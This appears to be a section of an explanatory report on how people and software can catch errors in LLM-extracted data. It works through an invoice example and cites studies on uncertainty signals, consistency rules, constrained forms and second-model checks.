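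Passages can omit relevant information from elsewhere in the document. When the answers were lists or summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the LLM's explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, though that difference could be due to chance.

For the invoice, the passage beside the date field would read "Delivered 12 June", and the clerk could see at once that this was the wrong date. But a search for text matching "amount due: 412.50" would find the total on the first page. That passage would seem to confirm the wrong amount because it would not show the credit on the second page.

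### Showing doubts and choices

A system can also direct people's attention by showing which answers are doubtful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an LLM's answer when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". Irons and colleagues add that such phrases have also made people more accurate.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Some of the physicians learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. They also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three LLMs from different families.

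Physicians who saw a traffic-light signal and a general warning along with the recommendations scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the better results for any remedy, especially since all the physicians had training in AI. But the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the warning, because the same physicians got both.

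Warnings help only if they appear mostly on wrong answers. In Cohen and colleagues' law test, people who saw probabilities also doubted more right answers, so they were no more accurate. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, showing people the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference compared with showing the explanation alone. On the invoice, a model might flag the payment period, which it had to guess, but it would be unlikely to flag 412.50, because that figure appears on the first page.

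A chart needs a different kind of disclosure, because the model may have high confidence in a calculation that doesn't answer the user's question. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of a tool that broke data analyses into steps and assumptions that users could edit, which improved their ability to check and steer the results. For the film chart, an editable label such as "sum of all budgets in each year" would give users back the choice of calculation that an analyst makes from a menu.

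The label helps only if it matches the code and the reader thinks about it. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, all participants could see the AI's plan, but they still gave less accurate feedback when the plan had a fault.

### Checks that need no reader

At 33 seconds per field, checking 200 records with five fields each would take more than nine hours. Software can do some of this work almost instantly.

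The simplest method is a rule that compares values with one another. For the invoice, the rule is

quantity × price = net amount

With the record's quantity, the net amount would be 52 × 13.75 = 715.00, but the invoice's net amount is 343.75, so the software can stop the record. This works only if the model copies the net amount from the invoice. If it calculates the net amount from the wrong quantity, both amounts will be 715.00 and the software won't detect the error.

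Rules also can't detect a mistake that leaves the values consistent. The net amount and tax add up to 412.50, so the missing credit breaks no rule. The delivery date is a valid date, so it passes too. A rule could require the invoice date to be before the delivery, but it would reject genuine invoices that suppliers send afterwards.

The remedy for the payment period is to let the model leave the field empty. The model may not use this option, and the small open models in Usman's tests rarely did. Even when the field is left empty, the clerk may simply accept "30 days" if the screen suggests it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* found that advice discourages people from leaving a question undecided, so the clerk should see the invoice before any suggestion.

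The software then needs to hold doubtful records instead of paying them. Holding a record is worthwhile if

probability of an error × cost of a wrong payment > cost of a review

If a review costs 2 and a wrong payment costs 50, the firm should hold any record with more than a 4% chance of being wrong.

Holding records also makes the clerk's job easier to do well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records contain errors, and the software holds 30 of these along with 70 correct ones. The clerk then reviews 100 records with a 30% error rate instead of 1,000 with a 5% error rate. With errors this common, vague doubts are worth following up. But the other 20 faulty records go through unreviewed, so the firm should also review a random sample of the records it didn't hold.

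### Giving the model less to do

A model can't make mistakes in a part of the task that ordinary code does instead. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) tested this on requests to search computer programs, such as finding how a user's input reaches a database. In one setup, a model wrote the whole query in a specialised language. In another, it filled in a short form with the type of search and the names to look for, and fixed code turned the form into a query.

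Four open models each attempted 20 tasks three times. Each hidden-error percentage below is the share of attempts that ran minus the share that gave the right result.

| Model | Right, writing the query | Right, filling in the form | Hidden errors, writing the query | Hidden errors, filling in the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | 70.0% | 45.0% |
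| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 70.0% | 18.3% |

The form raised the two large models' accuracy by 15 and 25 percentage points. The small models gained much less, because they often filled in the form incorrectly and the software rejected it. The form still made unnoticed errors much less common. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote queries, 70% of its attempts ran but returned a wrong result, compared with only 18.3% when it used the form. Most of the remaining failures with the form were visible.

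Giving a model a smaller role doesn't help if it misunderstands the request. The large models filled in every form validly and still got more than 40% of results wrong. The larger Qwen model couldn't complete six of the 20 tasks in any arrangement, including one in which it worked through the problem with a set of tools. The models were old by 2026, so current ones would probably score higher. Narasimhan also wrote the code to cover all the benchmark's tasks, whereas real users will ask for things that a form doesn't allow.

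For the invoice, the model could copy the total and any credits into separate fields and leave the subtraction to code. This would prevent arithmetic mistakes, and a field labelled "credits" might prompt the model to look for them. If the model still missed the credit on the second page, the code would return 412.50, which is too high.

### What a second model can catch

Another option is to have a second model check the first model's output. The second model can catch slips that it wouldn't make itself, such as writing 52 instead of 25. It will miss errors that both models make, and earlier comparisons found that models tend to leave out the same information.

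Suppose a share s of the first model's errors come from causes that also mislead the second, and the second misses a share m of the rest. Then

errors left = original errors × (s + (1 − s) × m)

With 50 errors and m = 0.2, the second model misses 10 errors if the two models have no weaknesses in common. If they share the causes of 60% of the errors, it misses 34. Adding a third model with the same weaknesses would reduce this only to about 31, and adding more could not reduce it below 30, so agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems.

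The traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' trial used models from three families, which probably reduces the number of shared errors. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so all three might rate a popular misconception green.

A checker can also copy an error from the answer it is checking. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently before comparing its analysis with the doctor's. The researchers examined 29 cases in which the doctor answered first and 29 in which the AI did. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the first group and 3% of the second. When the doctor went first, those diagnoses were already in the conversation and apparently influenced the AI.

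A safer method is to give the second model the invoice without the first model's record, have it fill in the fields from scratch, and compare the results with code. The two models would probably disagree about the quantity, and the software could hold the record. But if a scanning program had dropped the second page before either model received the text, both would miss the credit and return 412.50, and only someone who opened the original invoice could find the mistake.
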